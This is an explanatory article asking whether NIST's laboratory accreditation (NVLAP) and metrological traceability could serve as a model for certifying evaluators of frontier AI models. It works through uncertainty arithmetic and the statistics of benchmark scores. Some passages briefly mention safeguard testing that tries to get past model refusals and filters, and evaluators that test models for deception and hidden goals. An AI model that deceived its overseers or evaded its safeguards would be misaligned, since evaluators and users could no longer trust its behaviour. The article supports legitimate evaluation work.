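# Accredited laboratories as a model for certifying AI evaluators: NIST, NVLAP and traceability to government tests

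## What do NIST, NVLAP and accredited laboratories do?

Laboratory accreditation is a formal finding by a third party that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests or calibrations. Governments and companies rely on it when they have to trust a measurement they did not make, such as the asbestos content of a school's insulation or the radiation dose on a worker's badge. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, maintains the national measurement standards. NIST also runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which judges whether laboratories are competent. The laboratories make the measurements and link their results to national standards through a chain of calibrations.

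This system has recently drawn interest as a model for AI testing. A small number of organisations test the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Like a school board with an asbestos report, policymakers who want to rely on these tests need to know whether the tester was competent and whether a second tester would have found the same thing.

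### NIST and the national standards

Congress founded NIST in 1901, and for most of its history it was called the National Bureau of Standards. Its functions, set out in Title 15, Section 272 of the U.S. Code, include to "develop, maintain, and retain custody of the national standards of measurement" and to give others the means of measuring consistently with them. NIST also keeps American standards compatible with those of other countries, calibrates and certifies other people's standards and instruments, and sells standard reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that a chemist can use to check an analysis. Section 272 also makes NIST responsible for coordinating conformity assessment between governments and the private sector. Conformity assessment means checking that a product or an organisation meets stated requirements.

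Some of the standards are large machines. A 2010 overview by NIST shows the deadweight machine that NIST uses to calibrate force sensors, which applies a million pounds of force and is the largest of its kind in the world. It also shows staff comparing NIST's voltage standard with that of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. An outside laboratory can send its own reference weight or voltmeter to NIST for comparison, or to another laboratory whose standards have already been compared with NIST's.

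NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It can tell a factory how far off its scales are, but it cannot make the factory check them.

### NVLAP and how its programmes begin

An accreditation body examines a laboratory's whole operation, because staff with a well-calibrated instrument may still misuse it, let the room get too warm or copy down the wrong figure. NVLAP does this work within NIST, which describes NVLAP as an independent, self-contained programme. But NIST's measurement scientists help to write NVLAP's technical criteria and often assess the laboratories that claim the highest accuracy.

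According to NIST's *History of NVLAP*, the Commerce Department established the programme in February 1976, and it covered its first field, thermal insulation, a year later. By December 2023 NVLAP ran 19 programmes, with about 630 accreditations worldwide.

NVLAP sets up accreditation programmes in response to legislation or outside requests. *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, the part of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) that governs NVLAP, requires it to set up a programme when legislation calls for one. When an agency or a private group asks for one, NVLAP's chief consults the interested parties and decides whether there is a need. A 1986 law on asbestos in schools led to the asbestos programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for the programme on radiation badges, and the National Security Agency asked for the one on the security of information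 technology products. An association of standards laboratories requested the calibration programme in 1991, and NVLAP took the first applications for it in 1994.

NVLAP's general handbook, *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), lists what a request for an accreditation programme must contain. The requester has to define the services to be covered, explain why the programme is needed, and estimate how many laboratories would apply and who would use them. It also has to state how much money and staff time it would contribute, and identify the standards or test methods the laboratories would follow and the organisations responsible for them. NVLAP accredits laboratories to carry out methods that somebody has already written down and maintains, so anyone asking it to accredit AI evaluators would need to have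 such methods already.

### One laboratory's path to accreditation

To get NVLAP accreditation, a company that calibrates weights for drug manufacturers must satisfy NVLAP's general handbook, a second handbook for its own field, and ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The standard's main requirements are in five clauses. The first covers impartiality and confidentiality, the second covers the laboratory's structure, and the third covers its resources (people, premises, equipment and the traceability of its measurements). The fourth and longest covers process: how the laboratory chooses and validates methods, handles the items it receives, keeps records, evaluates uncertainty, reports results and deals with complaints. The fifth covers the management system, which consists of the policies and records the laboratory uses to run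 itself.

*NVLAP Calibration Laboratories* (Guerrieri, Knake and Harper, 2024), the field handbook, allows any scientifically valid calibration method and sets no minimum level of uncertainty, so the company does not have to reach a particular accuracy. The company calculates how well it can measure and documents the calculation. NVLAP then checks the claim and holds the company to it.

The company starts with NIST's *General Application for New Laboratories* (2026), a five-page form. A representative signs a list of conditions, which include opening records to assessors, taking part in proficiency tests, and telling NVLAP within 30 days of any significant change in ownership, key staff, equipment or premises. The company also sends an organisation chart, its management documents, the list of calibrations it wants accredited, and the calculations behind its uncertainty figures. NVLAP requires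 the calculations as working spreadsheets, not PDFs, so that its staff can follow the arithmetic. NIST's *NVLAP Fee Structure*, updated in January 2026, lists a $1,000 application fee and a $5,750 annual administrative fee.

NVLAP then assigns assessors whose experience matches the work. The company may object to an assessor who has a conflict of interest or a prior business relationship. The assessors read the documents first and may send them back for correction. The visit normally takes one to five days, and a calibration laboratory usually gets a team for several days. The assessors work from a checklist so that every laboratory gets a comparable examination. They inspect equipment and records, interview staff, and watch technicians carry out calibrations. The company pays for the visit. NVLAP sets the fee case by case for most programmes, but the fixed fees it publishes range from $5,040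 for laboratories that analyse bulk asbestos samples to $23,000 for some that evaluate the security of information technology products.

Before leaving, the assessors hand over a written report of any faults, which NVLAP calls nonconformities. The company has 30 days to analyze the root cause of each one and send evidence that it has been corrected. If a correction will take longer, the company may send a plan with target dates and the names of the people responsible. NVLAP will not grant a first accreditation until the company has resolved every fault. Serious faults can require a second visit at the company's expense.

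The paperwork and the visit show that a laboratory works in an orderly way. Proficiency testing checks whether it gets the right answer. In a proficiency test, a laboratory measures an item and an organiser compares its result with a reference value. Guerrieri and colleagues require a calibration laboratory to pass at least one such test before accreditation, and afterwards to take part in one at least every four years in each field on its list. A laboratory with a good record may lengthen that interval if it gives NVLAP a risk analysis. The score, where it applies, is

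E<sub>n</sub> = (x − X) / √(U<sub>lab</sub>² + U<sub>ref</sub>²)

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and the two U terms are the uncertainties that the laboratory and the reference each state, at about 95% coverage. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

Suppose the company reports a test weight as 0.8 milligrams heavier than the reference value. If the company states an uncertainty of 1.0 milligram and the reference value has an uncertainty of 0.6, the score is 0.69 and the company passes. If it had claimed an uncertainty of only 0.3 milligrams, the same reading would have scored 1.19 and failed. A laboratory can therefore fail by overstating its precision, even when its reading is no worse than a competitor's. It can also pass by claiming a large uncertainty, but NVLAP publishes the claim, so customers will see it.

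If the laboratory meets the requirements, NVLAP's chief grants accreditation and issues a certificate and a scope of accreditation. For a calibration laboratory, the scope lists the property the laboratory measures, the method, the type of instrument, the range and the smallest uncertainty it can achieve. The company might be accredited for weights up to ten kilograms but not for thermometers. It is not allowed to report a smaller uncertainty than the one on its scope. If a report mixes accredited and unaccredited data, the company has to identify the unaccredited data and put a prominent warning at the start. NVLAP lists every accredited laboratory and its scope in a public directory.

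Accreditation lasts one year at a time. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years after that, and NVLAP may also make monitoring visits, some of them unannounced. NVLAP can suspend or revoke the accreditation of a laboratory that stops meeting the requirements, and it posts both actions on its website. A laboratory facing revocation has 30 days to appeal to the director of NIST, and an appeal puts the revocation on hold.

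### Calibration and testing, accreditation and certification

The company in this example is a calibration laboratory, which compares instruments or weights with physical standards. NVLAP separately accredits testing laboratories, which use what NIST calls a documentary standard, a text that specifies a test method or the characteristics a product should have. For example, a testing laboratory might fire bullets at a protective vest by a set procedure. It still needs calibrated instruments, such as one to measure the bullet's speed, but its verdict on the vest also depends on the written procedure.

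An organisation that runs an AI model through a fixed set of tasks and reports the results is more like the vest laboratory than the weights company. This is a second reason why the written method matters so much in any scheme for certifying AI evaluators.

Accreditation concerns a laboratory's competence, while certification is a formal statement that a product, system or person meets stated requirements. For voting machines, NVLAP accredits the laboratories that do the testing, and the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies the machines.

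NIST's overview page, *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, describes NVLAP accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence" that implies no guarantee of a laboratory's performance or data. Under the rules set out by Leaman and Hackett, a laboratory may not call itself "certified" because it has NVLAP accreditation. Any test report that refers to NVLAP must also warn the client not to use the report to claim product certification or endorsement by any US government agency.

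If NVLAP accredited an AI evaluator and the evaluator reported favourably on a model, that would not amount to government approval of the model. Because NIST is not a regulator, someone else would have to decide what result is good enough.

### Who needs accreditation, and who recognises it

NVLAP accreditation is voluntary unless another authority requires it. The law on asbestos in schools requires it by name for laboratories that analyse the samples. When the Federal Communications Commission began to require accreditation for laboratories that test personal computers, NVLAP's programme for electromagnetic testing grew sharply. A programme for AI evaluators might likewise draw few applicants until a law, an agency or a large customer asked for accreditation.

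Private bodies also accredit laboratories. The best known in the United States are the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). A regulator that wants accredited laboratories can name one accreditation body, as Congress did for asbestos, or accept any that meets ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies.

Recognition arrangements make the second option workable. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and each then accepts the others' accredited laboratories as competent, so exporters don't have to repeat the same test in every market. NVLAP was among the first to sign the arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), in 2000. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), took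 over the work of ILAC and its sister body for other kinds of accreditation, and launched its own recognition arrangement. ANAB's *International Recognition* lists ANAB as a signatory, and A2LA says the new organisation recognises it too.

Leaman and Hackett note that NVLAP may create special programmes, at an agency's request, for work that is inherently a government function, and that some of these may fall outside the arrangements for foreign recognition. A programme for testing AI models for national security risks could well be one of them, in which case its accredited evaluators might have no special standing in the UK or the EU.

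### The evaluators of AI

NVLAP has no programme for evaluators of frontier AI. Its July 2026 application form lists 19 programmes, from carpets to voting systems, and none covers AI evaluation. NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*, updated in March 2026, has no handbook on AI evaluation either. The closest programmes are those for software and information security, such as the testing of cryptographic products.

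The organisations that such a programme would cover do several different jobs. In a capability test, an evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone making a chemical weapon. In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to get past the refusals and filters that should stop a user from using those abilities. In an audit of company practice, the auditor reads the developer's documents and interviews its staff to see whether it follows its own safety policy. Capability and safeguard tests resemble laboratory testing, but an audit of practice is more like the inspections that NVLAP's own assessors carry out, and ISO/IEC 17025 was not written for such audits.

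METR, a nonprofit in California, is known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for deception and hidden goals. Commercial firms also evaluate AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry. Its partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, spelled "CAISSI" in the headline), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models. NIST therefore already has a programme that accredits laboratories, NVLAP, and an office that tests AI, but NVLAP does not accredit anyone to test AI.

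An evaluator currently needs nobody's approval to call itself one, and the developer often chooses who tests its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says safety claims rest entirely on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", which overstates a real dependence on developers, since CAISI also runs its own tests. There are many similar proposals, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys others from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the industry.

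One way to meet the complaint is to adapt the whole laboratory system. A government body, most obviously CAISI, would maintain a reference test for some dangerous ability, much as NIST maintains the standard for voltage. An accreditation body such as NVLAP would examine the staff and methods of outside evaluators and publish what each evaluator is competent to test. The evaluators would compare their own tests with the government's and state how closely the two agree. Someone reading an audit of a new model could then trace the result to the government test, with a stated uncertainty, as a drug manufacturer can trace the weights on its scales to a national standard.

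## What makes a measurement result traceable?

In metrology, the science of measurement, a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference and each calibration adds its share to the measurement uncertainty. This is the accepted definition, from the entry *metrological traceability* in the International Vocabulary of Metrology. The vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations agree on measurement terms. A drug manufacturer therefore needs more than a certificate with NIST's name on it to trace its weights to a national standard.

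A measurement result here means a value together with its uncertainty, so a value without one cannot be traceable. The reference it is traced to can be a physical standard, a unit as a laboratory realises it in practice, or a measurement procedure. To calibrate an instrument, a technician compares its readings with standards of known value, then uses that comparison to turn later readings into results. The laboratory has to document every calibration between the result and the reference, because the result is not traceable if any one is missing.

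NIST has adopted this definition, which comes from the vocabulary's third edition. A fourth edition is being prepared, and JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a decision in January to put the draft to a vote. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has a new chapter on properties that have names instead of sizes, such as a plant's species, and a separate entry on tracing them.

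### What each link needs

*Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) explains NIST's policy and lists what a laboratory must have in place at every link. The table applies this list to the calibration company from the previous section, which is now comparing a manufacturer's one-kilogram weight with one of its own.

| Required at each link | In the example |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | The mass of this particular weight |
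| A complete description of the measuring system | The balance, the company's working weight and the weighing procedure |
| A value with a documented uncertainty | 0.40 mg above one kilogram, give or take 0.23 mg |
| A complete specification of the reference | The company's reference weight, its value and the date of its last calibration |
| Running checks on the measuring system | Regular weighings of a check weight, plotted on a chart |
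| Running checks on the reference | Records showing that the reference weight was stable when the company used it |

The running checks are needed because a calibration describes an object only on the day it is done. If a technician scratches a weight the following week, the value on its certificate may no longer be correct.

Possolo and colleagues also give a checklist for a single calibration, most of which the customer carries out. Before sending its reference weight to NIST, the company weighs it repeatedly and charts the results. NIST inspects the weight for damage, compares it with a standard that NIST monitors, and returns it with a report. The company then repeats its own weighings, still using the old value, to find out whether the weight has changed. It then adopts the new value and checks the weight again just before using it.

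NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Weighing by Double Substitution* (2019) describes one way to make the comparison. The technician compares the standard and the unknown weight twice on the same balance and averages the two differences. Because the weights are nearly equal, the balance only has to measure a small difference accurately, and most errors in its scale cancel. The technician also adds a small weight of known mass to see how much the reading changes.

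A traceability chain can branch. The length of a metal bar depends on its temperature, so a laboratory that measures the bar may need a traceable thermometer too. As a practical rule, Possolo and colleagues say that a secondary measurement needs its own traceability if a change in it would alter the digits the laboratory reports.

NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Ensuring Metrological Traceability* (2019) also requires laboratories that measure mass to recalibrate at set intervals and show technical competence. Evidence of competence includes training records, comparisons with other laboratories, and accreditation. NVLAP accreditation therefore supports the chain of calibrations, but it cannot replace a missing one.

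### A chain of three comparisons

Suppose NIST calibrates the company's reference weight. The company uses that weight to calibrate a working weight, then uses the working weight to calibrate the manufacturer's weight. The figures below are illustrative standard uncertainties. Each is roughly the typical size of the error at one link in the chain.

| Comparison | Standard uncertainty | Squared | Share of the total |
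|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's standard with the company's reference weight | 0.02 mg | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Reference weight with working weight | 0.05 mg | 0.0025 | 19% |
| Working weight with the manufacturer's weight | 0.10 mg | 0.0100 | 78% |

If the errors at the three links are independent, they will partly cancel. The company therefore adds the squares and takes the square root, instead of simply adding the uncertainties:

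u = √(0.02² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = √0.0129 ≈ 0.11 mg

Doubling the unrounded figure gives about 0.23 mg. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true mass will lie within 0.23 mg of the reported value about 95% of the time.

Most of the combined uncertainty comes from the last link in the chain, the company's own final comparison. If NIST could make its comparison perfectly, the combined uncertainty would fall only from 0.114 to 0.112 mg. If the company halved the uncertainty of its final comparison, the total would fall to 0.073 mg. This manufacturer would therefore gain far more from a better balance than from a better national standard. Similarly, if an outside evaluator's own testing of AI models was erratic, its results would be unreliable even if the government test was very precise.

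The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If one fault affected all three comparisons in the same direction, the uncertainties could add directly, to 0.17 mg.

### When the reference itself moves

JCGM requires anyone who specifies a reference to include the time at which they used it, because references change, even the kilogram. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram. Scientists now define it through constants of nature, and national institutes compare their experiments to agree on a consensus value. BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, put a new consensus value into effect on 1 March 2026. It is 5 micrograms lower than the value set in 2023 and has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

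NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour*, a training notice from March 2026, tells mass laboratories how to respond to the new consensus value. Laboratories, especially those that do the most accurate work, should recalibrate their standards or adjust the values they report. Less accurate laboratories may leave their values alone if their uncertainty calculations allow for the change, and NIST gives a figure of 34 micrograms at one kilogram for this allowance. Every laboratory should name the new consensus value in its traceability statement.

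If the manufacturer in the example replaced 0.02 mg with 0.034 mg at the first link, the combined uncertainty would rise only from 0.114 to 0.117 mg. The kilogram can be revised without much disruption because the revisions are tiny compared with the errors further down the chain. A government AI test would need the same kind of dated label, but the difference between two versions might not be so small.

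### What NIST does not vouch for

Businesses often want to say that they or their products are "traceable to NIST". Possolo and colleagues accept the phrase only as shorthand for a result that is traceable to a standard NIST maintains, or through NIST to some other standard. Neither an organisation nor an instrument can be traceable. Using a weight that NIST has just calibrated does not guarantee that a company's next result is traceable, since the company could still use the wrong procedure or misjudge the uncertainty.

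NIST's policy on traceability, last updated in June 2024, makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting any claim that it is traceable, and the user responsible for judging that claim. A manufacturer that buys a calibration should therefore look for the items in the first table rather than rely on a NIST test number, which NIST says laboratories should neither use nor require as proof of traceability.

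NIST does not certify the traceability of other organisations' results, except in official programmes that it has approved. A practical reason, according to Possolo and colleagues, is that most of the necessary steps happen at the site of whoever claims traceability. NIST does not control what happens there or take part in the daily work.

NVLAP's assessors examine whether a laboratory can achieve and maintain traceability, but NIST does not vouch for an accredited laboratory's claim that a particular result is traceable.

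A traceable result may also be too uncertain for a particular use, because the definition does not limit the size of the uncertainty. NIST suggests that officials who check a calibration certificate ask whether the uncertainty is less than a third of the permitted error. The manufacturer's weight, with an uncertainty of 0.23 mg, would pass if the permitted error were 1 mg but fail if it were 0.5 mg, even though the chain of calibrations would be the same. JCGM adds that traceability does not ensure that no mistakes were made.

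A NIST calibration or test result applies only to the item tested, at the time of the test. A company that sends NIST one thermometer may not use the result to advertise others of the same model. The company may say that NIST periodically calibrates its primary standards, if that is true. The reference materials that NIST sells have expiry dates, and the buyer has to store them properly and keep records of how they were stored.

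A result traceable to a British standard is not automatically traceable to an American one, even though NIST recognises calibration certificates from other national institutes that have signed a mutual recognition arrangement. Possolo and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether the evidence justifies treating the two standards as equivalent. Good evidence would be that both institutes had measured the same item and done well.

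### The exception for gas standards

In its official programmes, NIST formally vouches for results that other organisations help to produce. The main example concerns air pollution. The 1990 Clean Air Act introduced emissions trading, which created a demand for accurate measurements of the regulated gases. The instruments that monitor emissions must be calibrated with pressurised cylinders of gas mixtures of known concentration, and NIST could not certify enough cylinders by itself.

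In 1992 NIST, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and specialty gas companies set up a programme for NIST Traceable Reference Materials. *The NIST Traceable Reference Material Program for Gas Standards* (Dorko, Kelley and Guenther, 2015) explains that the companies make and distribute the gases, and NIST assigns the concentration. NIST must already have a primary standard for a similar mixture. The concentration must match one of NIST's primary standards or lie between two of them.

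A company that wants to make a batch first agrees with NIST on how it will analyse the gas and what statistical limits it must meet. The company then fills the cylinders, analyses every one against a NIST standard, and sends NIST the data. NIST expects the concentrations within a batch to differ by no more than about 0.5%. If the data pass, NIST picks 10% of the cylinders and analyses them in its own laboratory. If its results agree with the company's, NIST certifies the whole batch with a single concentration and uncertainty.

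The company remains responsible after the sale. The programme requires a new analysis when a certification period ends, and the data must be sent to NIST. The period is shorter for gases that react easily, such as sulphur dioxide, than for stable ones such as carbon dioxide.

The companies being checked pay for NIST's work, but NIST alone assigns the concentration stated on the certificate. Under an earlier scheme, according to *Two new gas standards programs*, the EPA paid for the check and the producer assigned the concentration.

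The programme has greatly extended NIST's capacity to certify reference gases. NIST reports that over two years it certified 490 cylinders of its own reference gases and more than 2,100 under the joint programme. It also reports that twelve companies have produced over 18,000 of the jointly certified cylinders since 1995. Companies have used these to make an estimated one million working standards, known as EPA Protocol gases.

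Companies prepare and analyse the Protocol gases by a published EPA procedure, using a NIST-certified gas as the reference. NIST does not certify each gas individually, but it and the EPA set up a blind sampling programme in which NIST analyses some of the mixtures and compares its results with the producers' certificates.

Gas suits this arrangement unusually well because every cylinder in a batch holds nearly the same mixture, so testing 10% of them gives good evidence about the rest. The mixture also changes slowly enough for a certificate to remain valid. Possolo and colleagues mention only one other programme of this type, which covered optical filters and ended in 2005.

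### What "traceable to a government test" would mean

Under NIST's policy, only a particular result could be "traceable to a government test", not an AI model or an evaluator such as METR. To claim traceability properly, the evaluator would state the version of the model, the ability measured, the score and its uncertainty, and the date. It would also name the version of the government test that served as the reference, and describe each comparison between that test and its own.

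A laboratory that buys a NIST reference material still has to show that it used the material properly and worked out the uncertainty. An evaluator that obtained the government's questions and ran them would also have to show this for its test harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools, computing budget and grading rules.

Possolo and colleagues note that the national standard for some quantities is an agreed method, so the reference would not have to be a physical object. They add that where NIST offers no calibration, it may still publish a measurement protocol and the uncertainties a competent user should expect. A laboratory that follows the protocol and stays within those uncertainties may claim traceability to NIST. This is probably the closest precedent for a government AI test, although it remains to be shown that a test score can meet the other conditions, such as a clearly defined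 property and a credible uncertainty.

A traceable result can still be too uncertain to be useful. Suppose an evaluator met the requirements for traceability and reported that a model could complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 30 percentage points. A regulator couldn't tell from that result whether the model had crossed a threshold of 50%. Someone would have to decide in advance how much uncertainty was acceptable, because the definition of traceability sets no limit.

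The phrase would also overstate the government's backing. If CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, maintained the reference test under the present policy, it would be responsible for its own results, and the evaluator for the link between its results and CAISI's. Policymakers who wanted the government to vouch for an outside evaluator's score would need something closer to the gas programme. CAISI would repeat some of each evaluator's tests and assign the final result itself, which would require staff, computing power and access to the models.

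## Can a score on an AI test be a traceable measurement?

Only a measurement result can be traceable, so an AI test score first has to qualify as a measurement. It could qualify under NIST's definition. As Possolo and colleagues explain it, a measurement is an experimental or computational process that compares a property with a standard, estimates the property's true value and evaluates the uncertainty. The object measured can be "virtual", which would cover an AI model, but the property, the standard and the uncertainty are harder to establish.

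### Instrument, object and standard

The parts of an AI test correspond roughly to the parts of the weighing example.

| Part | In weighing | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The balance and the weighing procedure | The test harness |
| Object | The manufacturer's weight | One version of an AI model |
| Standard | The company's reference weight | The government's reference test |
| Measurand | Mass | The share of a defined set of tasks that the model completes |

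A test harness can give a wrong reading, just as a balance can. If an evaluator allows a model too few attempts or too little computing power, the score drops even though the model has not changed.

The analogy is weakest for the reference standard. A technician can put a reference weight on the balance by itself, but a reference test produces a score only when it is run on a model. An evaluator comparing its own test with the government's would therefore have to run both on the same model. This makes the reference test closer to an agreed method than to a weight. NIST accepts agreed methods as the national standard for some quantities.

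### What a pass rate counts

A pass rate is a ratio of two counts, the number of tasks a model completed and the number it attempted. Possolo and colleagues argue that a count needs two standards, one that defines the things to count and another, the sequence of whole numbers, that gives the count its value. They find the conventional view in metrology, that counts are traceable to the number one, too simple.

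Their example is a blood test in which a technician looks at 100 white blood cells and finds that 63 are neutrophils. No two neutrophils are identical, so the standard has to include a varied collection of images and a description of the features that identify the cell. The technician might report 63 neutrophils, give or take 8, mainly because another smear of the same person's blood would give a slightly different count.

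In AI testing, the grading rule defines what to count. Suppose a task asks a model to break into a practice computer and copy a secret file. Someone has to decide whether the model passes if it guessed the password, found a published solution online or needed a hint. Two evaluators might read the same 200 transcripts and disagree about eight of them, so that one reports 120 passes, or 60%, and the other 112, or 56%. A shared set of graded transcripts that included the odd cases would help them the way the images help the technician.

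Some grading rules are easier for another laboratory to copy than others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, an easily copied rule that accepts an answer only if it is the same as a stored one. But 17% used a language model to judge at least some answers, and 13% used human ratings. When a model is the judge, the standard has to include the model's version and instructions, since a different judge may count different answers as correct.

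### Levels and categories

Some AI tests produce a level or a category. Possolo and colleagues accept that such results can be traceable, though not to the International System of Units (SI), which includes the kilogram and the metre. Such a result must instead be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises and accepts.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is one such reference. It consists of ten minerals, numbered from talc (1) to diamond (10). A geologist places a specimen on the scale by finding which of the ten it scratches and which scratch it. The numbers rank minerals by hardness, but the difference between two numbers has no meaning.

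Evaluators already use ordered scales for AI risk. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, rates the severity of requests from one to five, based partly on how malicious they are. A committee of three AI models chose the same level as human experts 91% of the time, and every disagreement was by a single level. This agreement is good evidence that graders can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show whether a request at level five would lead to more harm than one at level four.

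A laboratory can state the uncertainty of a level or category as a set of probabilities. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a position in a strand of DNA that is adenine with 93% probability and one of the other three bases with 7%. An evaluator could likewise report that a request belongs at level four with 85% probability and at level three or five with 15%. The usual score for proficiency tests would not work, because it subtracts one result from another. An organiser would instead have to count how often the laboratories agreed and, when they disagreed, by how many levels.

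### Quantities defined by a procedure

Rockwell hardness, which manufacturers use to check metal, is probably the closest physical counterpart to an AI test score. On the C scale, which is used for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force. It raises the force, returns it to the starting level, and measures how much deeper the cone sits. The hardness is 100 minus one for every 0.002 mm of extra depth, so an extra 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60.

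Low, Gettings and colleagues, in *Rockwell Hardness*, call a Rockwell hardness number "method-dependent" and say that no other kind of measurement can check it independently. A differently shaped cone or a larger force would give a different number, and neither number would be wrong. Yet companies widely use Rockwell tests to control production and to decide whether to accept a delivery of metal. To compare results, they need reference materials, such as metal blocks of assigned hardness. Laboratories that follow the written method can still disagree, and NIST has published a guide to the causes.

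A government body could define an AI score in the same way, as the share of 200 specified tasks that a model completes with specified tools, a set number of attempts and a fixed computing budget. The choices built into the test harness would then be part of the definition, just as the cone and the forces are part of the definition of hardness.

Possolo and colleagues classify Rockwell C hardness as an ordered property, although laboratories express it in numbers. Steel at 60 is harder than steel at 30, but not twice as hard. Similarly, a model that passes 60% of the tasks in a test has completed twice as many as a model that passes 30%, but it is not necessarily twice as capable.

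### Fixed questions or all similar questions

AI researchers often don't report the uncertainty that a traceable score would need. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The size of the uncertainty depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two possibilities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set.

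Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, or 60%, with one attempt at each. The usual formula gives the standard error:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the same work, this simple method is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. Results vary because some tasks are harder than others and because the model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Only the model's inconsistency makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, since the set of tasks is fixed. Generalized accuracy applies to a wider population of tasks, so the evaluator might also have drawn an easier or harder set.

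The figures below assume that inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the variance and differences between tasks for the rest.

| Standard error | The 200 fixed tasks | All similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Ten attempts per task | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

Repeating the 200 tasks gives a very precise score for those tasks, but the evaluator needs more tasks to learn much more about the wider population of tasks. NIST also points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

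Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a population and estimates them together with the abilities. The team tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. When the assumptions held, it gave about the same generalized accuracy as simpler methods, with less uncertainty. It does need more assumptions, though analysts can check some of them against the data.

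The method can also expose problems in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. The method can also reveal differences that average scores hide. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On questions about a table of penguins, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt at a question to the next, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the models were less consistent, and the questions differed less in difficulty.

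A government reference test could use either kind of accuracy. If every evaluator ran the same secret questions, their results would be benchmark accuracies, and fairly small differences between them would be detectable. But a regulator usually wants to know how well a model can hack in general, not just on 200 particular exercises. An evaluator that wrote its own questions could compare its results with the government's only if both sets of questions came from the same population.

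Someone would have to define that population and sample from it properly. Current benchmarks often don't do this. Bean and colleagues found that more than a quarter of benchmarks included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain, and 17% used random sampling for at least some questions. If an evaluator did not choose tasks at random, the 3.5 points may understate how far the score is from the model's performance on the wider population.

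### The spread between harnesses

The 3.5 points also leave out any error from the harness. Suppose several competent evaluators gave the same 200 tasks to the same model, each with its own harness, and the harnesses alone made their scores differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. This figure is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard uncertainty of one evaluator's score is

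√(3.5² + 5²) ≈ 6.1 points

With ten times as many tasks, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 1.1, but the combined uncertainty falls only to 5.1 because, as in the chain of weighings, it depends mostly on the largest source of error.

This could change a decision. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 50%. If the evaluator considers only the choice of tasks, the 95% range around a score of 60% runs from about 53% to 67%, and the model appears to be over the threshold. With the harness included, the range is about 48% to 72%, and the evaluator cannot be sure that it is. Even with 2,000 tasks, the range would reach just below 50%.

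Using several harnesses would reduce the uncertainty more. If the evaluator ran the 200 tasks on each of four independent harnesses and averaged the scores, the combined uncertainty would be about 4.3 points. This is lower than the uncertainty of the 2,000-task test and takes only 800 runs.

Whether the 5 points belong in the calculation depends on the measurand, the quantity being measured. If the government's definition specifies the harness, most of the spread disappears, because an evaluator with different tools is measuring something else. Only the error from copying the harness imperfectly remains. But if the regulator wants to know what a model could do for a skilled attacker, who will choose their own tools, the spread belongs in the calculation. Specifying one harness would then make results from different laboratories agree better without making the regulator more certain of what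 an attacker could do with the model.

### Does the score measure danger?

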